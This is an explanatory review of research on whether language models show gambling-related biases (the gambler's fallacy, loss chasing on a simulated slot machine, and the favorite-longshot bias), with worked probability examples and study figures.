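Language models rarely commit the gambler's fallacy when a question asks about it directly. The clearest sign of it is that OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 switched between heads and tails too often when they made up coin tosses. When models predict the next outcome from a record of earlier ones, their mistakes tend to be in the opposite direction, because they expect the recent past to continue.

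Studies use the same name for four different tasks:

| Task | Example | Sign of the gambler's fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the odds | Give the chance of tails after a fair coin lands heads | An answer above 50% |
| Predicting | Name the next toss after five heads in a row | Tails more than half the time |
| Generating | Make up 50 tosses of a fair coin | Too many switches and too few long runs |
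| Betting | Choose a stake after five losses in a row | A larger stake because a win seems due |

For the first two tasks, the measure is the probability the model gives each outcome. For generated sequences, one common measure is the alternation rate, the share of tosses that differ from the toss before. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of TTHTHHTH and HTTTTTTT. A fair coin produces each with a probability of 1/256, but most people find the first more random. Its alternation rate is 5/7, or 0.71, and the second's is 1/7, or 0.14, while a fair coin averages 0.5. A coin that lands tails 80% of the time averages 0.32, so the right comparison is a coin with the same bias. The other common measure is the longest run of identical outcomes, which averages about six in 50 tosses of a fair coin.

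### When is it right to expect a run to continue?

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. If the chance of heads is q, the chance of five heads in a row is q⁵. Averaged over all values of q, this comes to 1/6. The same average for six heads in a row is 1/7. After five heads, the chance of a sixth is therefore

(1/7) / (1/6) = 6/7,

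or about 86%. In general, after k heads in n tosses, the chance that the next toss is heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2). If the observer knows that the coin is fair, however, the chance stays at 1/2, because no run of results can change a bias that is already certain.

Most real cases lie between these two. Suppose the observer thinks the coin is fair but allows a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has two heads. After five heads in a row, the chance of another is about 52%, and after ten it is 75%. Doubt about how a coin is weighted can only make heads more likely after a run of heads, so it can't justify the gambler's fallacy. Expecting a reversal makes sense when each outcome makes a repeat less likely, as when cards are drawn without replacement. If the first five cards from a shuffled deck are red, 26 of the remaining 47 are black, so the next card has a 55% chance of being black.

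### Asking about a fair coin

Bini and colleagues asked models to imagine tossing an unbiased coin 150 times in a row, with the last toss landing heads, and to state the probability of tails on the next toss. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each gave the rational answer in all 100 attempts.

This was an easy test. The prompt mentioned only one head, not a run, and described the coin as unbiased. The fallacy is also a textbook example, so the models had probably seen many explanations of it during training. All four models got a perfect score on only one other of the ten questions about beliefs, and that question is just as famous. It asks whether Linda, a former student activist, is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist.

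The models did worse on less famous questions about a closely related mistake, the belief that a small sample should resemble the population it comes from. (Someone who believes this about coins will expect tails to come up soon to even out a run of heads.) One well-known question asks whether a large or a small hospital will record more days on which over 60% of newborns are boys. The answer is the small hospital, because small samples vary more, and Llama 3 70B answered rationally 88% of the time. A second question applied the same principle to post offices that register 25 or 100 young men a day, asking which would record more days with an average height of six feet or more. Llama 3 70B made the usual human error on this question every time.

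GPT-4 got both of those right but failed a third question, about two urns with the same mixture of red and green beads. A player draws nine times from an urn of 10 beads or fifteen times from an urn of 100, putting the bead back after each draw, and then guesses the majority color. Only the number of draws matters. If 60% of the beads are red, most of the draws will be red 73% of the time with nine draws and 79% with fifteen. GPT-4 chose the small urn in all 100 answers, as people tend to. It can evidently know that coin flips are independent and still misunderstand random samples in other ways.

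A more recent benchmark, *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), lists "randomness misperception", including the gambler's fallacy, among eleven kinds of bias but does not test for it. The benchmark uses one existing dataset for each of four families of biases, and the dataset for the family that includes randomness misperception covers seven other biases, such as favoring whichever option comes first. Its finding that three models made order-dependent choices 30% to 66% of the time therefore doesn't show how models judge random sequences. Huang and colleagues also mention earlier work in which GPT models showed the fallacy when predicting sequences, but they give no figures.

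### Making up coin tosses

Bigelow and colleagues asked OpenAI models to generate 1,000 random tosses of a weighted coin, with a stated probability of tails between 5% and 95%. They collected 200 sequences from each model at each of 13 probabilities and analyzed the first 50 tosses of each sequence. Text-davinci-003, a model from late 2022, switched sides more often than a real coin with the same weighting would, and produced shorter runs. GPT-4 showed the same pattern more weakly. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, showed no clear bias.

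That ranking makes GPT-3.5 Turbo look better than it was. When the stated chance of tails was above 50%, most of its sequences ended up repeating tails, which would hide any tendency to switch too often.

Over 50 tosses of a fair coin, the share of tails has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points across sequences. The share varied less than it should in text-davinci-003's sequences and even less in GPT-4's. GPT-4 switched between heads and tails less excessively than the older model, but it kept its totals closer to the stated odds, as we would expect from someone who thinks every small sample must look typical.

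The team described the bias with a rule in which the probability of tails on the next toss is twice the stated probability of tails minus the share of tails in the last five tosses, kept between 0 and 1. For a fair coin, if one of the last five tosses was tails, the probability of tails on the next toss is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. After five heads in a row, tails is certain, so the rule never produces a run of six, while a fair coin does so in about 54% of 50-toss sequences. The rule matched text-davinci-003's sequences better than a real coin did.

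The rule comes from a theory about people, who may misjudge randomness because they can keep only the last few outcomes in mind. That explanation doesn't apply to a language model, which has the whole sequence in its input. Bigelow and colleagues suggest instead that the internet contains many sequences that people wrote or selected to look random, and that later training made it easier for models to draw on them. They also found that text-davinci-003 repeated certain stretches of 20 tosses far more often than their rule predicts. Some of the apparent bias may therefore come from copying stock sequences, though not all of it, since the model also produced thousands of different stretches.

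The results for a stated chance of exactly 50% support this suspicion. The models mostly wrote heads and tails in strict alternation, which gives an alternation rate of 1 and a longest run of 1. By these measures, the sequence shows the most extreme gambler's fallacy possible, but hardly anyone would call it random. The pattern disappeared at 49% and 51%, so the team used 51% for its main comparison. A change of one percentage point would not remove a belief about coins, so the alternation may be a memorized pattern.

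The generation results are good evidence that these models simulated coins badly, but weaker evidence that they expected tails to be due. GPT-4 gave the right odds in all of Bini and colleagues' trials and still produced sequences that were too balanced. People can likewise know the odds and still fail to write down a convincing random sequence. Open models with more than 50 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 2, gave similar results to OpenAI's. All of these models are now old, and a current model that can run code doesn't need to invent coin tosses.

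### Predicting from a record

In forecasting tasks, some models make an error closer to the hot-hand belief. In a chart-forecasting task from Bini and colleagues, the smaller models' forecasts treated past movements as too persistent. Each value in the series equaled ρ times the previous value plus random noise. When ρ is 0, the values are independent, and the best forecast is the long-run average, whatever the last value was. The smaller models overestimated ρ most when it was low, as people do.

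The large models' one-step forecasts became more biased when the prompt described the formula behind the series, although the same information had not affected people. Their error in forecasting five steps ahead may be less serious than it looks, because ρ is estimated as the fifth root of the slope that links the forecast to the latest value, which magnifies small errors. If a forecast rises by only 0.01 for each one-point increase in the latest value, the implied ρ is 0.40, so an almost flat forecast can look like a strong belief in momentum.

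Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters on a coin of unknown bias. They gave the models a list of 8 to 64 tosses, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were heads. After k heads in n tosses, the right probability for heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2) under a uniform prior. For six of the models, they measured the prediction in two ways, as the probability the model gave to heads as the next word in the sequence and as its answer when asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses.

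A model's next-word prediction and its stated estimate often disagreed. For 64 tosses, the formula implies that the prediction should rise by 0.97 points for each one-point increase in the share of heads. Llama-3.1-8B's next-word prediction rose by 0.74, so the model continued a heads-heavy sequence with more heads. Its stated estimate rose by only 0.02, so the estimate was nearly the same whatever the record contained. Qwen3-8B's stated estimate rose by 0.20, or by 0.96 after the model counted the heads aloud. Asking a model about a coin and having it continue the tosses can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

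A model with the gambler's fallacy would have a slope below zero. The slope was below zero for one model, Google's open Gemma-3-12B, which gave heads a lower probability as the next word when more of the eight previous tosses were heads. This would be a mistake whether or not the coin was fair. But Gemma-3-12B is fairly small, and Li and colleagues left its next-word predictions out of their main tests because those predictions also moved in the opposite direction to new evidence. Its behavior may be due more to the format of the prompt than to the gambler's fallacy.

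In the study's closest test to a coin of known fairness, models were told to assume a particular probability of heads and then shown sixteen more tosses. A model that accepts the instruction should ignore those tosses. All six models did so when asked how many heads to expect in 100 tosses, but four changed their answers in the hot-hand direction when asked for the probability of heads on the next toss. The instructions ranged from a plain assumption to an order to disregard all observations, and only the plain assumption leaves much room to argue that updating was reasonable.

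Models also gave old evidence too little weight. Suppose a coin has landed heads in 32 of 64 tosses and then lands heads in 12 of the next 16. The formula gives a 45/82, or 55%, chance of heads on the next toss. The nine models treated a written-out record of 64 tosses as if it contained only 20 to 53. A model that treated it as 20 tosses would put the chance of heads at 23/38, or 61%. Such a model relies too much on the recent tosses, whereas the gambler's fallacy would lead it to expect tails to catch up.

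Reasoning corrected most of this. When three of the open models reasoned first, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether the prompt listed them or only summarized the counts. Among commercial models from 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave both forms of evidence a weight near 64, but GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a full record.

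None of these experiments gave a 2026 frontier model a long streak from a coin it knew was fair, so they don't directly test the fallacy in the newest models. A model that counts tosses and applies the rules of probability should answer 1/2, and the older models' perfect scores on the easier question also suggest that the newest models would. The experiments also didn't test streaks inside a longer task, where nobody asks for a probability.

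### Betting after a run

A person can choose a bet based on a run of past outcomes without having a mistaken belief about the odds. On an American roulette wheel, 18 of the 38 pockets are red and 18 are black, and a bet on either color loses 5.3 cents per dollar on average, whatever came before. Switching to black after a run of reds costs nothing extra. The fallacy increases expected losses when it leads someone to bet more, or to keep playing, because a win seems due.

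In Horowitz and Plonsky's experiment, people came to act as if a rare outcome was becoming due, but the two small models mostly followed the latest result. Neither model had to choose a stake, however. In slot-machine experiments, where models choose their stakes, some have explained their bets in terms that match the gambler's fallacy. A model that raises its bet after several losses may expect a win or may only be trying to recover the money, and the size of the bet alone doesn't show which.

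## Do models chase losses when they gamble over many rounds?

Small language models from 2024 and 2025 often gambled until their money ran out when they could choose their own stakes, and almost never did when every bet was $10. The evidence is strong that they kept betting after losses, but weaker that they raised their stakes to win the money back. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a model from 2026.

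Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had language models play a simulated slot machine. The press covered the first version of the paper, a preprint that tested four models. Ynetnews' *Top AI models show signs of real gambling addiction, mimicking human behavior* described the four as among the world's leading models, although all of them were their makers' smaller, cheaper models. The November 2026 version, for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, tests six models, adds many controls and drops the strongest claims.

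### A machine that loses 10 cents per dollar

A model starts with $100. In each round it can either bet or stop and keep its balance. A bet wins 30% of the time and pays three times the stake, so each dollar bet returns 0.3 × $3 = $0.90 on average. A risk-neutral player would therefore do best to stop before the first bet.

In half of the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model could bet anything from $5 to its whole balance. Lee and colleagues also varied the prompt by including or leaving out each of five short passages, giving 32 versions. The passages told the model to set its own target, told it to maximize its reward, suggested that the machine might have a hidden pattern, stated the payout, or stated the 30% chance of winning. Each model played 3,200 games, 50 for each combination of prompt version and bet type.

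| Model | Bankrupt, $10 stakes | Bankrupt, chosen stakes | Total staked per game, chosen stakes | Average loss, chosen stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 21.3% | $128 | $11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 6.3% | $82 | $7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $177 | $27 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | $483 | $52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $570 | $60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5.4% | $182 | $17 |

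Bankruptcy rates were low at $10 stakes partly because a player with $100 needs at least ten rounds to lose everything. The chance of losing the first ten in a row is 2.8%. The models stopped after 1.8 to 9.0 rounds on average, so most of their games could not have ended in bankruptcy.

A model's bankruptcy rate is also a poor guide to how much money it loses. Gemini 2.5 Flash went bankrupt more than twice as often as Claude 3.5 Haiku but lost about half as much money, because it bet a lot at once while Claude kept making smaller bets. Gemini lost everything on its first bet in 320 of its 769 bankrupt games. Those bets were reckless, but they weren't loss chasing because no loss came before them.

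### Measuring loss chasing

Lee and colleagues measured each game with three indicators, all based on the share of its balance that the model staked. Suppose a model plays three rounds and then stops with $150:

| Round | Balance | Stake | Share staked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $20 | 20% | Loss |
| 2 | $80 | $20 | 25% | Loss |
| 3 | $60 | $45 | 75% | Win |

Betting aggression is the average share of the balance staked, which is 40% for bets of 20%, 25% and 75%. Extreme betting is the fraction of bets that risk at least half the balance, here one in three. Loss chasing is the average percentage increase in the share staked from a losing round to the next bet. If the first two bets lose, the share rises by 25% after the first loss and by 200% after the second, so the loss-chasing score is 112.5%.

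Across the six models, the share staked rose by 58% after a loss when the model chose its stake and by 10% when the stake was fixed. When models chose their stakes, betting aggression was also 19 percentage points higher and extreme bets were 19.5 points more common.

The 10% can't be loss chasing, because the model didn't choose the stake. It arises because the balance shrinks after a loss while the bet stays the same. A $10 bet is 10% of a $100 balance but 11.1% of the $90 left after losing it, a rise of 11%. The same thing happens in the second round of the example, where the model repeats its $20 stake and still gets a positive score.

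This mechanical rise grows quickly with the size of the bet. If a player stakes a share s of the balance, loses, and stakes the same number of dollars again, the share rises by s/(1 − s), which is 11% when s is 10% and 43% when s is 30%. If fixed stakes averaged a little over 10% of the balance, chosen stakes averaged roughly 30%. Models that repeated the same stake after every loss could therefore have produced much of the 58%. The games with $10 stakes are the natural baseline, but they correct only for the small rise that $10 stakes cause.

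The score also doesn't match the difference in bankruptcies between models. Averaged over both kinds of game, it was lower for Llama-3.1-8B (0.17) than for Gemma-2-9B (0.31), but Llama went bankrupt 13 times as often as Gemma when the models chose their own stakes.

### Larger stakes or more rounds?

A model that can bet $100 at once can go bankrupt more easily than one that can only bet $10. To control for this, Lee and colleagues gave both groups the same maximum bet. One group had to bet the maximum in every round, and the other could bet any amount up to it. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in bankruptcy, first for the fixed bets and then for the chosen ones.

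| Model | Maximum $10 | Maximum $30 | Maximum $50 | Maximum $70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 → 2 | 0 → 20 | 4 → 26 | 0 → 40 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 → 12 | 2 → 40 | 30 → 56 | 2 → 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 → 16 | 12 → 66 | 66 → 84 | 20 → 62 |

In all twelve comparisons, models went bankrupt more often when they chose their own stakes, even though they staked less per bet. But every game in the table used the prompt with all five added passages. With the plain prompt, two of the three models never went bankrupt at any maximum, whether or not they chose their stakes, and Gemini went bankrupt slightly less often when it chose its stakes at two of the four maximums.

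Some of the gap for the GPT models comes from their refusal to play. When the only bet available was $70, GPT-4o mini made at least one bet in 36% of games and GPT-4.1 mini in 64%. When they could bet less, both played every game. Refusals don't explain Gemini's gap, because it played all 50 games under both rules at the $70 maximum. With fixed stakes, it bet $64.50 a round for 2.9 rounds on average. With chosen stakes, it bet $47.90 a round for 5.9 rounds and went bankrupt three times as often. Lee and colleagues also compared games at the same cumulative stake, using six thresholds from $100 upward, and bankruptcy was higher with chosen stakes at all six. At the lowest threshold, the gaps ranged from 4 to 14 percentage points, and the confidence intervals overlapped because each group had at most 50 games. The team chose the thresholds after the runs, so the consistent direction is the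 main evidence.

A further test on Llama-3.1-8B isolated which freedom mattered:

| Who sets the stake | Bankrupt | Average stake | Bets again after first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game, at $70 | 2% | $67.80 | 18% | 1.0 |
| The model, once, up to $70 | 5% | $36.60 | 45% | 1.9 |
| The model, every round, up to $70 | 85% | $30.90 | 100% | 15.9 |
| The model, every round, up to $100 | 80% | $31.10 | 100% | 15.1 |

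Letting models choose a new stake every round raised the bankruptcy rate from 5% to 85%, while the average stake fell. Letting them choose a stake only once, or raising the maximum stake, made little difference. Lee and colleagues conclude that the bankruptcies come from betting again after a loss, not from large bets. This fits the ordinary meaning of chasing losses, being unable to quit while behind, better than it fits their own indicator, which measures rising stakes.

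Llama, an 8-billion-parameter model, may also keep betting because the prompt asks for an amount every round. In the games where it could revise its stake, it bet again after the first loss every time. We would expect this from a model that follows the form of the question, whether or not it is trying to recover its money.

### Setting a target

In the second main experiment, models chose from four investment options each round: a 10% chance of nine times the stake, a 25% chance of 3.6 times, a 50% chance of 1.8 times, or their money back, which ended the game. The three risky options all lose 10% of the stake on average, so a model's choice among them reflects its preference for variance rather than better calculation.

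Telling models to set their own target raised the average bankruptcy rate across the six models from about 19% to 36%. The increase was 33 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 27 for GPT-4.1 mini, 21 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 3.7 for Llama and 0.3 for Gemma. Telling models to maximize their reward had a smaller effect. For Claude and Gemini together, the bankruptcy rate was 34% with the plain prompt, 39% with the instruction to maximize reward and 53% with the instruction to set a target. The size of the maximum bet mattered more than any prompt. Raising it from $10 to $70 increased the bankruptcy rate from 5.8% to 46.5% when the stake was fixed. Letting models choose the stake, which had a large effect on the slot machine, mostly made these games longer.

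A target changes which bets are sensible. On the slot machine, a player trying to turn $100 into $200 has about a 45% chance if they always stake just enough to reach $200 with one win, or their whole balance when that is not enough. With $10 stakes the chance is only about 25%, because the player makes many more bets and each one loses money on average. A player who cares only about the target should therefore bet big and accept a high risk of ruin. By that standard, the instruction itself explains some of the extra bankruptcies.

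This defense doesn't apply to a player who raises the target during play, because a target that rises once it is reached doesn't set a stopping point. In the commercial models' investment games, Lee and colleagues counted a target only when the model attached an amount to words such as "goal" or "aim for". By that count, models raised their target during play in 37% of games with the target instruction alone and in almost none with the plain prompt. All four commercial models also raised targets more often under the target instructions when the team counted only increases made after the balance had reached the old target.

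### Stating the odds and giving the answer

The plain slot-machine prompt gives neither the payout nor the chance of winning, and only eight of the 32 versions give both. Without both, a model can't calculate that it should stop, though the prompt does place the machine in a casino, which is a strong hint that the odds are unfavorable.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the missing odds explain the losses in four of the models when they chose their own stakes. Stating the odds seems to help a little, but far from enough to prevent bankruptcy. Among prompts with the same number of added passages, bankruptcy was 5 to 8 percentage points lower when the prompt stated the odds. Without that control, bankruptcy was higher when the prompt gave both numbers: 32% against 17% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 79% against 70% for Llama. But those prompts also tend to contain more of the other passages, and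 bankruptcy rose from 11.5% with no added passages to 59% with all five.

Lee and colleagues think that extra passages give a model more material to justify a risk. A simpler explanation is that the instructions to set a target and to maximize reward raised bankruptcy most, and a prompt with four or five passages always contains at least one of them and usually both.

Telling five models that the game had negative expected value and that stopping at once would maximize expected value worked better than stating the odds. When the models could choose stakes of up to $70, the bankruptcy rate fell from 32% to 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 15% to 0% for Gemma and from 82% to 47% for Llama. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this test, with or without the instruction. On average, the gap in bankruptcy rates between chosen and compulsory stakes shrank from 22 percentage points to 8.

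Telling a model the answer doesn't show much about whether it could work it out, but it does help separate the possible causes of its losses. Gemini and Gemma stopped losing everything once they were told the answer, so their earlier losses look more like a failure to calculate, or to act on a calculation, than a persistent preference for risk. Llama still went bankrupt in nearly half of its games after reading that it should stop, plausibly because such a small model follows instructions poorly.

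Sample games in the prompt had less effect. Only one of six comparisons using commercial models showed a clear difference between a sample with cautious bets and one with escalating bets. When Gemini could choose its stakes, it went bankrupt in 21% of games after the cautious sample and 52% after the escalating one. Both samples contained an accounting error that overstated the balance after a win, and the overstatement was larger in the escalating one.

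### What the models wrote

The models' explanations sometimes resemble those of a gambler who has lost money. GPT-4o mini, down to $70 in the investment game, wrote that it needed to recover from its last loss and would aim for $100. Claude 3.5 Haiku, at $66, calculated that it needed $34 more to reach its own $100 target.

Lee and colleagues counted such remarks by searching the replies for phrases like "recover", "win back" and "recoup". After a loss, this language was 4.8 to 17.7 percentage points more common in five of the six models when the models chose their stakes than when the stakes were fixed. Talk of patterns rose in four models and fell in Gemini and Llama.

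Keyword counts don't distinguish between a model endorsing an idea and rejecting it. One reply the team prints as an example of loss recovery is from GPT-4.1 mini, which noted that three losses might tempt a player to raise the bet to recover faster, then warned that this could drain the balance. The word "recover" counts as loss chasing whether the model endorses the idea or warns against it. The keywords also mix up opposite beliefs about chance. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that three losses in a row suggested "a potential cold streak". One of the team's word lists counts mentions of a cold streak as the gambler's fallacy, but expecting a cold streak to continue is the hot-hand belief. The prompt also reported how many rounds the model had just lost in a row, so some talk of streaks may only repeat the prompt.

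Lee and colleagues acknowledge that no human checked the keyword rules. To test whether the results depended on one list, they wrote a second list of 30 expressions from the concepts in established gambling questionnaires, then removed phrases that the target instruction itself could have supplied. Gambling language was still more common with the target instruction in all six models, by 3 points for Llama and up to 42 for GPT-4.1 mini. The wording of the replies therefore changes with the prompt, but a word count can't show whether the reasoning in them drives the bets.

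### What moves the bet inside the model

The weights of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B are public, so Lee and colleagues could examine the models' internal activations at each decision. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of separate features, and fitted a formula to predict the three indicators from those features. They first removed the variation that the balance and round number could predict. On the slot machine, the features explained about 17% of the remaining variation in Gemma's betting aggression and 11% in Llama's. For loss chasing, the figures were 6% for Gemma and 11% for Llama.

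These numbers are modest, and a simple record of the game does nearly as well. In one test on Gemma, the record explained 14% of the variation, the features 17%, and both together 20%. With a more detailed record of 65 variables, the features added a useful amount under one way of splitting the data and almost nothing under the other. A monitor that used the features could improve somewhat on one that used only the bets.

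Predicting bets is weaker evidence than controlling them, so the team also tried steering the models. They computed a direction by subtracting the average activations in rounds with unusually small bets from the average in rounds with unusually large ones. Removing this direction cut Gemma's average bet from 6.6% of the balance to 2.8%, and Llama's from 21.1% to 15.9%. Adding it raised Gemma's bets by far more than any of twenty random directions did, but the effect on Llama was clear only at the highest steering strength. In Gemma, adding the direction also had a somewhat larger effect after a loss than after a win.

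The direction based on the sparse features predicted the bets, but adding or removing it didn't change them. The sparse features seem to be the problem, because steering with a direction fitted the same way to Gemma's raw activations did change the bets, from about 3% to 21% of the balance. The team also tested whether a direction from one task would affect Gemma's behavior in another. Seven of ten combinations worked as predicted, one short of the pass mark the team had set beforehand. The three that failed all involved a third game, a wheel of fortune with hidden odds, which Gemma already chose to spin 82% of the time.

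The 2025 preprint made much stronger claims from a different experiment on Llama. It reported 441 features that controlled gambling and concluded that AI systems "have developed human-like addiction mechanisms at the neural level". The 2026 version calls the evidence from its readouts correlational and uses "addiction-like" to describe behavior that resembles clinical signs of problem gambling.

The newer wording is right. Any difference in a model's behavior comes with some difference in its activations, so finding a direction that raises bets doesn't tell us whether the betting is compulsive, obedient or careless. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defines gambling disorder by impairment or distress in a person's life. A model that loses $100 of play money has neither, so the parallel with people is limited to the pattern of bets.

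### Would a newer model do the same?

None of the six models was a frontier model even in 2025. The reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested chose close to rationally in single gambles, and the newest OpenAI models are nearly risk neutral without extended reasoning. A model that calculates the slot machine's expected value and acts on it would stop immediately, so 2026 models will probably go bankrupt much less often when the prompt gives the odds. But single gambles don't test how a model behaves after twenty rounds, when it has been losing and has set itself a target.

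The closest published experiment in 2026 used an older model, GPT-4.1. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026) had it play slot machines with hidden odds for up to 50 rounds, in the role of a rich, middle-income or poor person. The rich character played 1.1 rounds on average, the middle-income one 7.8 and the poor one 37.4. Dubedy attributes this to prospect theory, with the poor character gambling because it sees itself in the domain of losses. But the prompt told the rich character to preserve its wealth and the poor one to take calculated risks, which is enough to produce the ranking. Playing on also wasn't always a mistake, since one machine broke even on average and another favored patient players. The poor character's bets stayed small, at about $7 on average.

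More recent models do lose money when they gamble for longer on harder problems. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had agents bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League football season, using real bookmakers' odds and years of match data for building forecasts. Every model lost money on average, and the best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%. Only 3 of 25 runs ended in profit, and several models went broke in some runs.

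The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, which gives the stake that makes a bankroll grow fastest in the long run. For a bet that wins with probability p and pays r dollars of profit per dollar staked, the share of the balance to stake is

f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r.

On Lee and colleagues' slot machine, the chance of winning p is 0.3 and the net payout r is $2 per dollar staked, so the Kelly stake f is −0.05, which means no bet. In football betting, the bettor has to estimate p, and a wrong estimate can be expensive. Suppose a bet pays even money and a model estimates a 55% chance of winning. The formula then gives a stake of 10% of the model's balance. If the true chance is 48%, the model stakes that 10% on each such bet and loses an average of 4 cents per dollar staked.

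KellyBench therefore mainly tests whether agents can beat the bookmaker's margin of about 5% and recognize when they can't. Agents had to bet at least once each matchday, which makes it a poor replication of a game in which the best move is to leave. But penny bets satisfied the rule, so an agent that doubted its forecasts could have kept nearly all its money. Grady and colleagues report that models failed to adapt their strategies after losing. This resembles Llama's persistence on the slot machine, but the researchers didn't measure whether models raised their stakes after losses.

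The only close evidence on late-2026 models comes from outside gambling and concerns how they react to bad luck, which differs by developer. In *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), models wrote a lesson after the more reliable of two tools failed by chance. The failure then barely affected the next choice of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but it led Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and four others to abandon the better tool more often.

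## Do language models overbet longshots?

Nobody appears to have tested language models for the favorite-longshot bias in the standard way, which is to let them bet freely and compare their average returns at long and short odds. The closest evidence suggests that models bet on too many longshots when they rely on their own forecasts, mainly because they overestimate the chance of unlikely outcomes. Most models that could see the market's odds stayed closer to the favorites, though Claude Opus 4.8 was the clearest exception.

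### How large is the bias in human markets?

The bias is large on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange for contracts on future events. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) analyzed more than 300,000 contract prices from 2021 to April 2025. Buyers lost over 60% of their money on contracts that cost less than 10 cents and made a small profit on contracts above 50 cents. The average contract lost about 20%. Roughly a third of the prices were 10 cents or less, and a 60% loss on a third of the contracts would account for nearly all of that average.

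Polymarket's figures are smaller and less certain. Its longshots lost 19 cents per dollar, but the margin of error includes zero. The bias also varies by subject. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found it in crypto and politics whether they weighted each contract or each dollar equally. In sports, longshots made money under both methods, which is surprising because researchers first documented the bias at racetracks.

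Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices on both exchanges with how often the events happened. His measure is a slope, b, in the formula

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds implied by the price,

where the log-odds of a chance p are ln(p / (1 − p)). A slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, so longshots cost too much. On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before a market closed and 1.32 more than a month before. If a is zero, a slope of 1.32 means that contracts priced at 10 cents win about 5% of the time. Political contracts had a slope of 1.83 between two days and a month before closing, which would put the figure below 2%.

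The bias reverses in weather contracts near the end. Their slope in the last hour was 0.69, so a 10-cent contract would win about 18% of the time and be underpriced. Qiu and Qiu (2026) likewise found in *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* that favorites were overpriced in the last 12 hours. Le left out prices below 5 cents, so his slopes may not hold for the longest shots.

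### Why do people overpay for longshots?

Probability weighting is the simplest explanation. With a gamma of 0.61, a 2% chance gets a weight of about 0.08. A bettor with linear utility would pay up to 8 cents for a ticket that pays $1 and is worth 2 cents on average. At that price, the bettor loses 75% of the money in the long run. Adding Tversky and Kahneman's curved value function lowers the highest price to about 6 cents.

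A love of risk could produce the same behavior. Someone who treats the 2% chance as 2%, but whose utility is the payoff raised to the power 1.55, would also pay 8 cents.

Bettors may also be comparing payoffs. A racing card prints odds such as 20–1 but not the chance of winning, which people must infer, so a longshot stands out by its large payoff. *The Longshot Bias Is a Context Effect* tests this idea on 127,313 British races. At given odds, a bet returned less if the previous day's races had offered mostly safer bets. The estimated difference in return between the two extremes was 31 cents per dollar. The odds in the following day's races, which bettors couldn't have seen, made no significant difference. In laboratory experiments, the bias disappeared when people saw each bet on its own or could easily compare the chances. A person might therefore overpay for longshots at the racetrack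 and still choose sensibly in an experiment that states the chance of winning, and the same could be true of a model.

These habits don't have to affect prices, however. Whelan (2022), in *Risk Aversion and Favorite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market*, points out that bettors who love longshots can still look for the bookmaker with the best odds, so competition pushes the odds toward the true chances. He explains the favorite-longshot bias by combining disagreement among bettors with risk-averse bookmakers. Suppose a favorite has an 80% chance, bookmakers keep 5% of the money, and bettors' estimates are spread evenly between 75% and 85%. Betting on the favorite looks worthwhile only to the 8% or so of bettors who put its chance above 84%, while the longshot looks worthwhile to the 39% who put the favorite's chance below 79%. Bookmakers therefore take most of their bets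 on the longshot, where their profits vary most, and if they are risk-averse they will offer worse odds on it.

Traders on Kalshi trade with one another, and Bürgi and colleagues used both kinds of explanation for the longshot bias there. In their model, disagreement explains why traders who accept an offer do worse than those who post one. To reproduce the bias in both groups, they added a slight tendency to overestimate small chances.

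Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found longshot losses on Polymarket among traders at every level of experience and in markets with no reported fees, so inexperience and fees can't be the whole cause. The tenth of accounts with the strongest habit of buying longshots made 27% of the next month's purchases below 10 cents, but their returns were about the same as those of other longshot buyers.

### Three questions about a model

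A single model could overbet longshots in the sense that it overweights small probabilities, is risk-seeking, or reacts to payoffs on a card. Each of these needs its own measurement. Disagreement among bettors and caution among bookmakers matter only in a market.

| Question | How to measure it | What the bias looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model overestimate unlikely events? | Compare its forecasts with how often the events happen | Events it gives a 5% chance happen 2% of the time |
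| Does it pay too much at known odds? | Sell it tickets with a stated chance of winning | It pays 8 cents for a 2% chance of $1 |
| Do prices show the pattern when models trade with each other? | Run a market where the experimenter knows the true chances | Contracts priced at 8 cents win 2% of the time |

### Do models overestimate unlikely events?

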